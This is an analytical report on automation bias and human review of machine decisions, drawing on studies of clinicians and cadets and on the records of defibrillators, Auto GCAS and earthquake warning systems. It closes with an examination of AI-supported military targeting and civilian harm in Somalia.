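The civilians came from an older study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) examined who relies too much on machines, as Patriot missile crews apparently did in fatal accidents in 2003. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI, compared with 25% for those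 with moderate scores and 16% for those with the highest.

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as showing that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, beginners trust it too much, and experts know its limits. But they measured how often people switched, regardless of whether the advice was right, so a low rate could mean that experts spotted the errors or that they ignored good advice. The top of the scale also had few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

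### Injured children and a simulated AI

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested 35 surgeons, doctors and other clinicians on simulated cases of badly injured children. Each watched 12 cases on video, with limited time to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed a neurosurgical procedure. In some cases the clinicians had no help. In others a screen summarised the findings as they came in, and in the rest it also showed an AI recommendation at the end of the report. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its 408 recommendations wrong.

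Clinicians' odds of making a right decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no help (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7), and their decisions took no longer. They received a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions, but switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only two of these. In six others, they had not yet answered when they saw the recommendation, and then chose wrongly.

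Correct recommendations did not change many answers either. After seeing one, clinicians corrected a wrong answer in 15 decisions but kept it in 51. In about a third of all decisions, they had moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared.

These counts give rough values for the formula. Clinicians reached the right answer in 36 of the 71 decisions where they saw a wrong recommendation, so q was about 51%. They reached a wrong answer in 69 of the 203 where they saw a right one, so s was about 34%. Out of 100 recommendations, 75 right and 25 wrong, they would correct about 13 of the wrong ones and replace about 26 of the right ones with wrong answers. Their review would leave about 38 wrong decisions, compared with 25 if the hospital had followed the machine. If every error does the same harm, review at these rates reduces harm only when the machine is wrong more than about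 40% of the time.

This result is a reason for caution about human review, but it does not show that hospitals should let software decide. The researchers set the software's accuracy at 75%, and a real system might not reach that. Most of the decisions were also borderline, and without help the clinicians got only about 55% right. They could not examine the child or ask questions, as they could at a bedside.

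The benefit of the recommendations is also less certain than it looks. Answers that clinicians settled on before the recommendation appeared were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% when they had only the summary, although they had seen the same kind of information in both cases. Part of this gap arises because the first figure excludes wrong answers that clinicians later corrected, and the rest may be chance.

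### Why the order matters

Radiologists in an earlier experiment were much easier to mislead. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 of them to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

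One likely reason for the difference is that the trauma clinicians had usually decided before the machine's advice arrived, while the radiologists saw it while judging the image. Three experiments that Mastrianni and colleagues discuss, all with non-experts, fit this explanation. In the first, participants saw the AI's prediction at the start, and those with less time were less likely to move away from a wrong one. In the second, participants made their own decision first, and those with less time were less likely to accept the AI's advice, so hurried people seem to stick with whichever answer came first. In the third, participants under time pressure worked faster when the advice came first, with about the same accuracy.

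The West Point results are limited in what they can show about targeting, because the cadets had to commit to a judgement before they saw any advice, while targeting software such as the Maven Smart System shows its answer first. An army could require officers to record their own judgement before they see the software's answer. That would probably reduce automation bias, but it takes time and tends to make people less willing to accept advice, whether right or wrong.

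Checking was also unusually easy for the cadets in the rounds the researchers analysed, because the guide showed what to look for. People defer to a machine more when its advice is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. An officer who receives a set of coordinates may have no such guide. The review adds that explaining a recommendation does not reliably help, and sometimes makes people trust a wrong recommendation more.

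People may review a machine's advice less carefully when the machine is more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved 500 correct targets in a row will probably only glance at the next one. The West Point survey could not reproduce this situation because it had only ten rounds and its advice was wrong half the time.

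Experience helps in some tasks, but experienced reviewers can still follow wrong suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less experienced doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases better with a language model's suggestions, while specialists did not improve. Biased suggestions removed much of the gain. Software may therefore help most where staff are least able to catch its mistakes, such as in a small hospital at night.

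In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), participants gave AI predictions too little weight, more because they overrated their own judgement than because they underrated the AI. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy the researchers found was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people who could see its prediction. This resembles the limited autonomy that the Swedish dispatch trial suggested. But the experiment did not involve life-or-death decisions, and under this policy no person would see the AI's confident mistakes, which are the most dangerous.

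### What users say they would accept

Surveys and exercises measure how much error users say they would tolerate. In tabletop exercises, where participants talk through an imaginary disaster, emergency managers in Florida were open to using information that was only 50% accurate if they got it within a day. Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data* attributes this finding to Thomas Manzini, a researcher at Texas A&M University who builds software that assesses damage in drone images. It does not report how many managers took part or how Manzini put the question.

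The managers have a good reason to value speed. Drone teams at recent disasters delivered up to 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than the experts on the scene could look through. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) report in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* that their software assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes during Hurricanes Debby and Helene. They think such software could speed up decisions by at least a day, but they have not yet measured its effect on a real response.

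Whether 50% accuracy is useful depends on how many categories the software sorts buildings into. If one neighbourhood has lost 160 of its 200 houses and another has lost 40 of 200, software that correctly labels 70% of the destroyed houses and 70% of the surviving ones would flag 124 houses as destroyed in the first and 76 in the second, so a manager would know where to send most of the crews. At 50%, it would flag 100 in each, and the map would not show which neighbourhood was hit harder. If the software instead sorts buildings into five levels of damage, as Manzini's does, 50% is far better than guessing, and many of its errors may be off by only one level.

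Manzini's best model had a macro F1 score of 0.554 when tested on disasters that were not in its training data, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. Macro F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value for each level of damage, then averages across the levels, and a perfect score is 1. Such a model could help a manager choose between neighbourhoods, but it would be a poor guide to whether a particular house has collapsed.

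Manzini and colleagues trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies. The practitioners asked only one question about how the researchers had evaluated the model, and wanted to know instead whether its output would fit their existing maps and procedures. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, nine expected to use the system in the next hurricane season, 11 said "maybe" and one said no. The 70 who did not answer may have been less keen.

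During the two hurricanes, a member of the research team inspected every result before it went to an emergency manager. Managers who tolerate errors under that arrangement have not agreed to let the software send out crews by itself. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) reports that in a later exercise the building assessment worked well on all eight missions that filmed buildings. The exercise adds little evidence about accuracy in a disaster, because the images did not come from one and the researchers could not test every level of damage.

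Other emergency managers are warier. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a case study based on workshops with American managers, found that most remained cautious and worried about bias and about being unable to see how a system reaches a decision. Both findings can be true, because a manager may accept a rough damage map but distrust software that recommends whom to evacuate.

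Staff at American emergency call centres also seem open to AI. In a survey of 1,379 of them, 86% were at least somewhat comfortable with its use in call-taking, and 49% named automated triage as one of the tools that would most reduce their workload. Among the centres already using AI, 10% were trying out automated triage or virtual assistants. The figures come from *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* (Elichai, 2025). Elichai founded Carbyne, which sells software to such centres, so he has an interest in the result. The triage he describes groups calls about the same incident and moves urgent ones forward, while people still decide who gets help.

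These answers are understandable from overworked people, since 74% of respondents reported open positions at their centres. But call handlers can say whether a tool would make their shifts easier without knowing how many urgent calls it would wrongly put at the back of the queue. The survey did not include callers, who are most at risk from such errors.

There is little evidence on military officers. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier work by Lushenko and Sparrow, which found that military respondents trusted AI in principle but were conservative about its use and oversight. The West Point cadets had a similar outlook. They were more enthusiastic than the civilians about AI's benefits but also more likely to call it dangerous. Asked whether AI is more accurate than people, more cadets disagreed than agreed, by about seven percentage points, while more civilians agreed than disagreed, by about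 27 points. None of the cadets had yet commanded troops in battle, where a superior may be waiting for an answer.

Such pressure can change how people behave. One surgical trainee in the trauma study said, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says". Others feared legal trouble if they overruled the machine and the patient died. People answering an anonymous survey have neither fear, so they may seem more independent than they would be at work.

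Attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour even within a survey. In the West Point data, people who thought well of AI were no more likely than others to follow its wrong advice. The nine-country study found a link between trust in AI and switching answers, so attitudes probably have some effect. A commander who wants to know whether a unit will catch the software's mistakes would still learn more by planting wrong targets in an exercise and counting how many the officers approve.

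## Service records of automatic life-saving systems

In some emergencies nobody can approve a machine's decision, because the pilot has fainted, the bystander cannot read a heart tracing, or an earthquake's shaking will arrive in ten seconds. Engineers have let a few machines act by themselves in such cases for years, and their records are the strongest evidence that autonomous decisions can save lives.

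### Defibrillators

Many people who collapse in cardiac arrest have ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's main chambers quiver instead of pumping. An electric shock can end the quivering, but it does not restart a heart that has no electrical activity. An automated external defibrillator (AED), the kind that hangs on the wall in railway stations, has to distinguish between these two conditions.

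The defibrillator records the heart's electrical signal through two pads on the chest and measures the height, speed and regularity of the waves for several seconds. It classifies fast, disorderly waves above a minimum height as fibrillation, but not a nearly flat line or an orderly rhythm at normal speed. If a shock could help, the device charges and unlocks its button. Otherwise the button stays locked, so a bystander cannot shock someone who has only fainted. Chest compressions distort the signal, so rescuers normally stop them every two minutes for a new analysis. These pauses reduce the patient's chance of survival, according to *A Reliable Method for Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*.

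Under the American Heart Association's 1997 guidance, an AED should detect more than 90% of clear cases of fibrillation. Its specificity should be above 99% on normal rhythms and above 95% on flat lines and other rhythms that a shock cannot help. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* reports on 3,144 decisions in 285 real cardiac arrests. The device detected 94.9% of the rhythms that needed a shock. Its specificity was 100% on normal rhythms, 99.7% on flat lines and 99.3% on the rest. About four-fifths of the decisions came from an algorithm that starts its analysis during compressions, which is harder.

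The sensitivity figure is probably too high, because the study included only patients for whom the first analysis had recommended a shock, which left out anyone whose fibrillation the device missed at the start. The device usually tries again two minutes after a miss, which makes a single miss less serious. But the misses probably fall on the same few patients, because a faint signal tends to stay faint. If the misses were independent, the device would miss the same patient twice in a row less than once in 300 times.

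Wrong shocks seem to be rare. Hulleman, Blom and colleagues (2018), in *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator*, describe a 47-year-old man whose AED first decided correctly against a shock. Then his heart's main chambers stopped beating, and the device mistook the small waves from the upper chambers for ventricular fibrillation. Its minimum wave height was 0.08 millivolts, lower than in some other AEDs, which helps it catch fainter fibrillation but makes this mistake more likely. The researchers found the error only because they were studying the device's stored recording. Not every case has a recording, so Menant, Lavignasse and colleagues (2025), in *Automated external defibrillator*, could study only those children treated by the Paris Fire Brigade whose AED signals were available.

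In a pilot study, trained ambulance staff classified heart rhythms almost as accurately as an automated external defibrillator (AED), and about as quickly. Betzer and Lyngby, in *Meeting abstracts from the first European Emergency Medical Services congress (EMS2016)*, showed 20 rhythms to 14 Danish ambulance staff, who classified 93% correctly in an average of 6.4 seconds each. An AED classified all 20 correctly in 6.7 seconds each, but 20 rhythms are too few to show that AEDs are almost always right.

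The best evidence on survival comes from a randomised experiment with lay people, the Public Access Defibrillation Trial of 2004. Researchers trained volunteers at 993 North American sites, such as shopping centres and apartment blocks. At some sites the volunteers learned only cardiopulmonary resuscitation, and at the others they also had automated external defibrillators (AEDs). At the sites with AEDs, 30 of 128 people in cardiac arrest survived to leave hospital, compared with 15 of 107 at the other sites. Volunteers without an AED could not give a shock, so the trial compared a machine's diagnosis with no diagnosis. It is good evidence for letting a machine make the diagnosis where no expert is present, though a person still had to fetch the device, attach the pads and press the button.

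*The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* describes a defibrillator that monitors hospital patients and can shock them without anyone pressing a button. Doctors in Europe tested it on 117 people. It can also run in an advisory mode, and the article argues that doctors should decide in advance when and how it may act.

### Aircraft that avoid the ground

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. Its computer tracks the aircraft's position, speed and direction and carries a digital map of the terrain. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment. The system steps in only when this escape path is about to lose its safe margin above the ground. It then flies the escape and returns control to the pilot. The pilot does not have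 to act but can override the system, according to Defence Blog.

The system waits so long because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. An earlier pull-up would spoil attacks and training runs, and pilots who had many of these nuisance activations would want to switch the system off. By the time it acts, an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already. Acting this late leaves little spare height if the map or the aircraft's estimated position is wrong.

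The Air Force credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a summary by the Air Force Research Laboratory. This count is much better evidence than Admiral Cooper's claim that every intercepted drone was a life saved, because the system acts so late that the aircraft would probably have crashed without it. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes the clearest case, in which the pilot had lost consciousness and could not have recovered by himself. A video from the cockpit display recorded the event.

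The laboratory also states that 75% of F-16 deaths come from flying a working aircraft into the ground and that the system can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, the system could prevent almost three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. But the 98% describes what the system should be able to do, and the number of saves alone cannot confirm it. With 11 aircraft saved and one lost despite the system, the success rate would be 92%, and with three lost it would be 79%. The laboratory's summary gives neither the number of losses nor the number of nuisance activations. The system also cannot keep an aircraft with a dead engine in the air or avoid an obstacle missing from its map.

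According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety, an outside body that conducted hundreds of site visits and interviews, called for giving automatic life-saving systems greater priority.

Airliners have a system that warns of another aircraft on a collision course but leaves the manoeuvre to the pilots. Eurocontrol, the agency that oversees European airspace, examined 1,184 of these warnings over 12 months and found that pilots followed the correct procedure in only 38% of cases, according to Air Freight News' *Pilots mishandle mid-air crash warnings, European report finds*. An incorrect response does not always end in a collision, and the warnings have still greatly reduced the risk. But if pilots respond as poorly to warnings about the ground, much of the benefit of Auto GCAS may come from the system flying the escape manoeuvre itself.

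A newer system takes over for much longer. When a twin turboprop lost cabin pressure in Colorado, Garmin's emergency system engaged automatically and landed the aircraft near Denver. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) describes this as the technology's first use in a real emergency. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious, but they chose to let the system finish the flight because of the ice, cloud and mountains around them. Even a system that fails half the time would have an even chance of succeeding once, so the landing does not prove that the system works, although it was widely taken as proof. Most of the evidence for its safety still comes from tests.

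### Earthquake warnings that stop trains

An earthquake sends out fast waves that do little damage and slower waves that do most of it. Sensors near the source detect the fast waves, and a computer estimates the earthquake's location and size and sends a warning ahead of the slower waves. The slower waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so they take about 29 seconds to reach a city 100 kilometres away. If the warning takes ten seconds to produce, the city gets about 19 seconds' notice, and a town 35 kilometres from the source gets none.

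Because the warnings give so little time, some operators have connected them directly to machines. Cal OES's *California Earthquake Early Warning Program*, from the state's emergency agency, lists fire-station doors among the uses, since a door that jams during an earthquake can trap the engines inside. In the San Francisco area, a warning automatically slows trains to 27 miles an hour, according to BART's *October 16* (2025). Trains return to normal speed within five minutes after a small earthquake, but after a large one they stop or move slowly to the next station, and crews inspect the tracks.

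The Los Angeles commuter railway Metrolink can stop its trains automatically after an earthquake warning. Metrolink's *Safety Innovation* (2025) reports that this first happened on 14 April 2025, when a magnitude 5.2 earthquake struck San Diego County. Three trains stopped, while others slowed down or only received a message, depending on the shaking expected where they were. The event shows that a warning can trigger the brakes, but not that anyone would have been hurt otherwise.

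Braking can help even if a train doesn't stop in time. The operator JR West expects new seabed sensors to give its bullet trains a 20-second advantage in a major earthquake, according to NewsNowGR's *Νέα τεχνολογία δίνει στα τρένα υψηλής ταχύτητας πλεονέκτημα 20 δευτερολέπτων* (2026). A train travelling at 300 kilometres an hour and slowing by 3.6 kilometres an hour each second would still be going 228 kilometres an hour after 20 seconds, but it would have lost 42% of the kinetic energy that does damage in a derailment.

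Japan's earthquake early warning system has the longest record. It issued 298 public warnings between October 2007 and March 2024, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *令和５年４月から令和６年３月までに発表した緊急地震速報の検証* (2024). It also issued 17,485 "forecasts", which have a lower threshold and go to railways, factories and other specialised users. The agency's *緊急地震速報の提供状況* (2026) lists eight public warnings in its monthly tables for April and June 2026. The computer sent them between 4.7 and 19.8 seconds after the first detection, with a median of about 10.5 seconds.

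The slowest of the eight was for the largest earthquake, a magnitude 7.7 off the north-east coast, because the early estimates of its magnitude were too low. The first estimate, 5.3 seconds after detection, was 4.7, and after 11 seconds the estimate had risen only to 6.2 (Japan Meteorological Agency, 2026). Each step in magnitude means about 32 times more energy, so the first estimate was too low by a factor of about 30,000 in energy. A large fault takes many seconds to break, and a computer that decides early has to estimate the magnitude from the start of the break. American engineers accept some of this error where there is least time to warn people. Since March 2024 their system, ShakeAlert, has limited its alerts for the first five seconds to places within 100 kilometres of the source, according to *Shakealert Version 3, Current Status and Future Possibilities*.

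ShakeAlert's alerts are nevertheless correct far more often than the cardiac arrest alarms in Copenhagen were. Marty's *CEEWS* reports 106 correct alerts, three false alerts and eight missed earthquakes in California between October 2019 and August 2024. That is a positive predictive value of 97% and a sensitivity of 93%. All three false alerts came from real earthquakes that the system had mislocated. *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that only one of 95 events along the whole West Coast up to September 2023 was not caused by an earthquake.

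The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* gives a less favourable count for almost the same period. It lists 12 missed earthquakes, because it includes five that the system detected but classed as too small. It adds that the earthquakes behind the public alerts caused only light shaking and little damage, so the system has not yet been tested in a destructive earthquake. Warnings to mobile phones often arrived after the shaking had started. *Quantitative evaluations of earthquake early warning performance using “Did You Feel It?”* (2025), based on user surveys, also found many late and missing alerts. A direct connection to a train's brakes avoids both the phone network's delay and the driver's reaction time.

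### When the warning is wrong

On 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. The system normally needs several stations to agree, and five did report shaking. But three had the same communications problem, a fourth had a broken sensor, and the fifth had picked up local noise, according to the US Geological Survey's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). Agreement between stations is a strong safeguard only if the stations fail independently. Staff were on watch but checked the data after the alert had gone out, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025).

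A larger failure followed in Japan at 12:40 on 16 October 2026, when the Meteorological Agency's computer warned of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake, with the strongest possible shaking from Hokkaido to central Japan. The real earthquake, near Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, had a magnitude of 6.9 and was barely noticeable in Japan. The agency withdrew the warning after eight minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s weather agency cancels mistakenly issued 9.9-magnitude quake alert, transit disrupted*.

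The first magnitude estimates were between 6 and 7, which was about right, but the figure then suddenly jumped to 9.9, UDN's *日本地震速報誤判9.9強震 手機警報大響、新幹線急停* reports. In 2020 the Japan Meteorological Agency had added a rule that rejected data from stations more than 700 kilometres from the source. Programmers left the rule out by mistake when they updated the system in 2022, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s false 9.9-magnitude quake alert in October caused by programming issues*. The computer therefore used data from about 1,800 kilometres away. A second programming error moved the calculated source closer to Japan. The computer calculates and issues warnings without any human step, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *日本气象厅称地震乌龙警报源于防误报功能失灵*.

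The agency's system had already made two related errors. In 2016, a faulty power supply at a single station produced a false forecast of extreme shaking, and the Japan Meteorological Agency promised in *緊急地震速報（予報）の誤情報の発表への対処策について* (2016) to set an upper limit on the magnitude. Ten years later, the system still issued a magnitude larger than any ever recorded. The other error came in June 2026, when the system mistook waves from a huge earthquake near the Philippines for a moderate one in northern Japan, according to the agency's *配信資料に関するお知らせ* (2026). Like the October error, it began with an earthquake far outside the network.

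The October error did little direct harm. In Sapporo, 14 trams stopped for several minutes. Bullet trains stopped on part of the line between Tokyo and Osaka and resumed at about one o'clock. It is unclear whether the false warning stopped the bullet trains. The operator first said that the warning had activated the railway's own safety system, according to FNN's *「びっくりした」緊急地震速報取り消しで各地混乱* (2026), but said that night that it was not the direct cause. UDN's *山梨強震影響！東海道新幹線東京至靜岡雙向停駛 核電廠運作正常* reports that in June the same safety system stopped trains for a real earthquake strong enough to damage buildings.

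Human review could not have prevented the October error without delaying warnings until they were useless. The agency needed eight minutes to withdraw the warning, while a typical warning has to go out in about ten seconds. The error may also make people take the next warning less seriously, a harm that counting stopped trains does not measure.

### Damage maps after two hurricanes

Unlike the systems above, the software that mapped building damage after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024 only advised. Its record is still useful because the software is a learned model and the team that built it published what went wrong.

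The software needed about 2.6 seconds per building, but the images took about a day to reach it, so a faster decision at the end made little difference. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions*, call this transfer the largest cause of delay. After Hurricane Helene, someone carried one set of images to the emergency managers by hand, so the software could not process it until the drone teams had left. The expected gain of a day or more depended on running the software near the drones, but in both hurricanes it ran at a distant site.

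To save time, the drone team sent the images of one coastal town, Dekle Beach, at reduced sharpness. The researchers judged the software's results invalid and withheld them. When they later ran the software on the sharp images, 82.6% of the buildings received a different label. Building outlines on existing maps also did not line up with the photographs, and correcting 46 outlines by hand changed 39.1% of the labels. These percentages are rates of disagreement between two runs of the software, not error rates, but whenever two labels differ, at least one must be wrong.

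A model that assesses road damage was also tested in the same hurricanes, and it processed about three square miles in five minutes. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025) reports that practitioners immediately inspected roads the model marked as damaged but largely ignored those it marked as clear, so they corrected its false alarms but had little chance of catching damage it missed. This helps explain why emergency managers say they can tolerate errors, but an ambulance driver could still meet a fallen tree on a road marked as clear.

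### Why automatic action worked, and where the reasons fail

The machines with good records do one narrow job. An AED makes one yes-or-no decision and Auto GCAS performs a single manoeuvre, so engineers can test most of the situations that matter. Japan's warning system also has a narrow job, but it failed when an earthquake happened outside the area its sensors cover. A machine must also detect when a case lies outside its job, which was the purpose of the lost 700-kilometre rule.

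These systems also respond to something that instruments can measure, but the signal must separate real cases from the rest well. Sepsis software uses measurements too, and most of the alarms from Epic's model were false. Many harmless conditions raise a patient's pulse or temperature, whereas very few things look like ventricular fibrillation.

A wrong action by these systems usually does little harm or can be reversed. A train that stops unnecessarily can start again, so h in the formula is small and a human check is not worth even a few seconds' delay. Auto GCAS is an exception because a violent pull-up could injure the pilot or cause a collision with another aircraft in formation. Its designers instead made errors rare by having the system wait until almost no other explanation for the flight path was left. Either approach can work because both keep e·h small. Automatic air defence has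 a narrow task and a measurable signal, but its errors can be irreversible, as when a missile hits an airliner.

Long testing is the condition that people most easily overestimate. Japan's earthquake warning system had been issuing public warnings for 15 years when an update removed one of its safeguards, and nobody noticed for four years. A service record is evidence only about the version of the software that was running at the time. A drill would not have found the fault, because it only shows that trains slow down when someone triggers the alarm. To find it, engineers would have had to run the updated program on recordings of distant earthquakes.

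Automatic systems have succeeded most clearly where almost no one could have done the task without them. For example, an unconscious pilot cannot pull the aircraft up, and a passer-by needs an AED to give a shock. Where trained staff are present and have time to think, as in an ambulance dispatch centre, a machine has to perform much better to achieve the same gain.

Most of these systems follow rules that engineers wrote. When Japan's system failed, the agency could identify the missing rule and restore it. The hurricane model learned from 17,624 labelled buildings, and no single rule explains why its labels changed with the sharpness of the images. A learned model could still achieve a record like the AED's. The heart association's targets concern only how often a device is right, so a manufacturer could test a learned program on the same recorded heart rhythms as a conventional one. Such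 a test is useful because fibrillation looks much the same from patient to patient. Disasters vary more, and when Manzini and colleagues tested their model on disasters it had not seen, its score was far from perfect. They conclude that human oversight is the only practical safeguard for now, and at Dekle Beach a person withheld the faulty map.

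## AI-supported military targeting: speed, volume and civilian harm

Defibrillators and crash-avoidance systems work well partly because they respond to a signal that means nearly the same thing every time. Targeting software rarely has such a signal. A pickup truck on a desert road looks much the same from above whether it carries fighters or farm workers, and a strike is irreversible. The best-known American and Israeli targeting systems are decision support systems, which find and recommend targets for people to approve but do not fire weapons. Their results therefore also depend on the staff who use them and the rules those staff follow.

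### Which steps the software speeds up

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to apply AI to drone footage, mainly using computer vision software that picks out people and vehicles. Google, its first technology partner, left in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir replaced it, according to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026). Palantir's Maven Smart System combines the detections with other intelligence on one screen. The system now takes in more than 179 data feeds, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), which draws on reporting by Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book about the project.

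American officers usually divide the targeting cycle into six steps. They find a possible target, fix it (identify it and establish its exact location), and track it if it moves. In the fourth step, called "target", they choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians, get legal advice and ask a commander for approval. Then they strike and assess the result.

Maven mainly speeds up finding and fixing targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, showed in a Palantir video how the software identifies possible targets and moves them into a queue for military leaders. Staff previously did this in eight or nine separate systems, "literally moving detections left and right", as Lyngaas quotes him. Part of the gain therefore comes from staff no longer copying data between programs by hand. This saves time without handing any judgement to a machine, and it probably prevents some typing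 errors.

People make at least two decisions before a strike. A targeter accepts or rejects the software's suggested target, and a commander later approves the strike. When officials say that humans make the final decision, they mean the commander. But Manson describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. This is one man's experience, and nobody has shown that the targets he accepted were wrong. Still, a commander will probably assume that the targeter checked each accepted target, so the commander can make a real decision about the strike without anyone having properly checked what the target is.

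### From 1,000 targets a day to 5,000

Vice Admiral Whitworth, a former director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, says a team of 20 people at Fort Bragg in North Carolina used Maven to outperform the 2,000-strong targeting cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike* (2026), by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, repeats his claim. Even if he is right, the claim is dated, and the hundredfold saving in staff can't all be credited to AI, because communications, satellite images and digital records also improved in the two decades between the teams. A present-day team without Maven would be a better baseline. The claim also covers only the teams' output, not their accuracy.

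Other staff may also have to do work that the 20 do not. Lyngaas, describing remarks by General Kurilla, the former head of Central Command, writes that more data meant more people were needed to review and approve possible targets. Both accounts can be true if the 20 only prepare targets and others approve them.

Manson reports the largest recent gain, with Maven's capacity rising from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after the military added language models, including Anthropic's Claude. Whitworth has given a much higher figure of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, equivalent to 24,000 a day, which he described as "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield". The two figures presumably count different things, since dismissing a possible target takes much less work than preparing a strike.

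If Manson's figures are right, the number of wrong targets stays constant only if the error rate falls to a fifth, for example from 10% to 2%. The Pentagon has not published an error rate for either volume of targets.

Checking 5,000 targets a day at ten minutes each would take about 833 working hours, or more than 100 people on eight-hour shifts. A team of 20 working twelve hours a day would have about 14 minutes per target if there were 1,000 targets a day, but less than three minutes if there were 5,000.

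However, the military strikes far fewer targets than the software can process. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Central Command said it had hit more than 12,000 targets in Iran by early April 2026. The war had begun on 28 February, so this was roughly 300 a day, compared with the 5,000 a day that the software could process. Spending ten minutes checking each target that commanders intended to strike would take about 50 hours of work a day, which half a dozen people could manage. Because officers can ignore most suggestions and check the rest, the volume of suggestions does not make careful review impossible, as critics sometimes imply it does.

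Whether ten minutes is enough depends on the target. An analyst can compare a missile launcher with a fresh satellite image in that time, but may need hours to find out who is sleeping in a house. If a proper check takes four hours, 300 strikes a day require 1,200 hours of checking, or 150 people working eight hours each. On the first day of the war, American forces hit about 1,000 targets, which would have required 500 people at the same rate. Planners had presumably prepared many of those targets in advance, but someone would still have had to check that the information was correct.

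### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's article, a joint project of Airwars and The Intercept, tries to test whether AI targeting reduces civilian harm. According to Manson, Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces, in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before its arrival with the two years after and found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm. The partner version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, adds that there is also no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate.

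*Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, reports that Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes before Maven arrived and 153 afterwards. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that killed or injured civilians rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five.

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. The first 64 strikes killed an average of 0.39 civilians each. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes and about 19 from more deaths per strike. A single disastrous strike could account for those 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians is less sensitive to one disaster. It rose from about nine in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but chance alone could easily produce that difference.

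The increase in strikes also has an obvious cause other than Maven. The Intercept (2020) reports that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure civilians. The Nation's *Death From Above* explains that the military could then attack anyone it considered a member of the militant group al-Shabab, whereas previously a target also had to threaten the United States. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) adds that lower-ranking commanders gained the power to authorise strikes. Shabibi names these changes himself, along with greater use of private contractors.

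The new rules came nine months before Maven, and strikes also rose before it arrived. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 American strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year, more than three times as many as in the year before. Maven was in Somalia for less than two months of that year. The later change of president also suggests that policy affects the number of strikes. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* reports 219 strikes in Somalia in Trump's first term but only 51 under President Biden, although the military kept developing Maven. A tool that finds more targets can make more strikes possible, but commanders and presidents decide how many to carry out.

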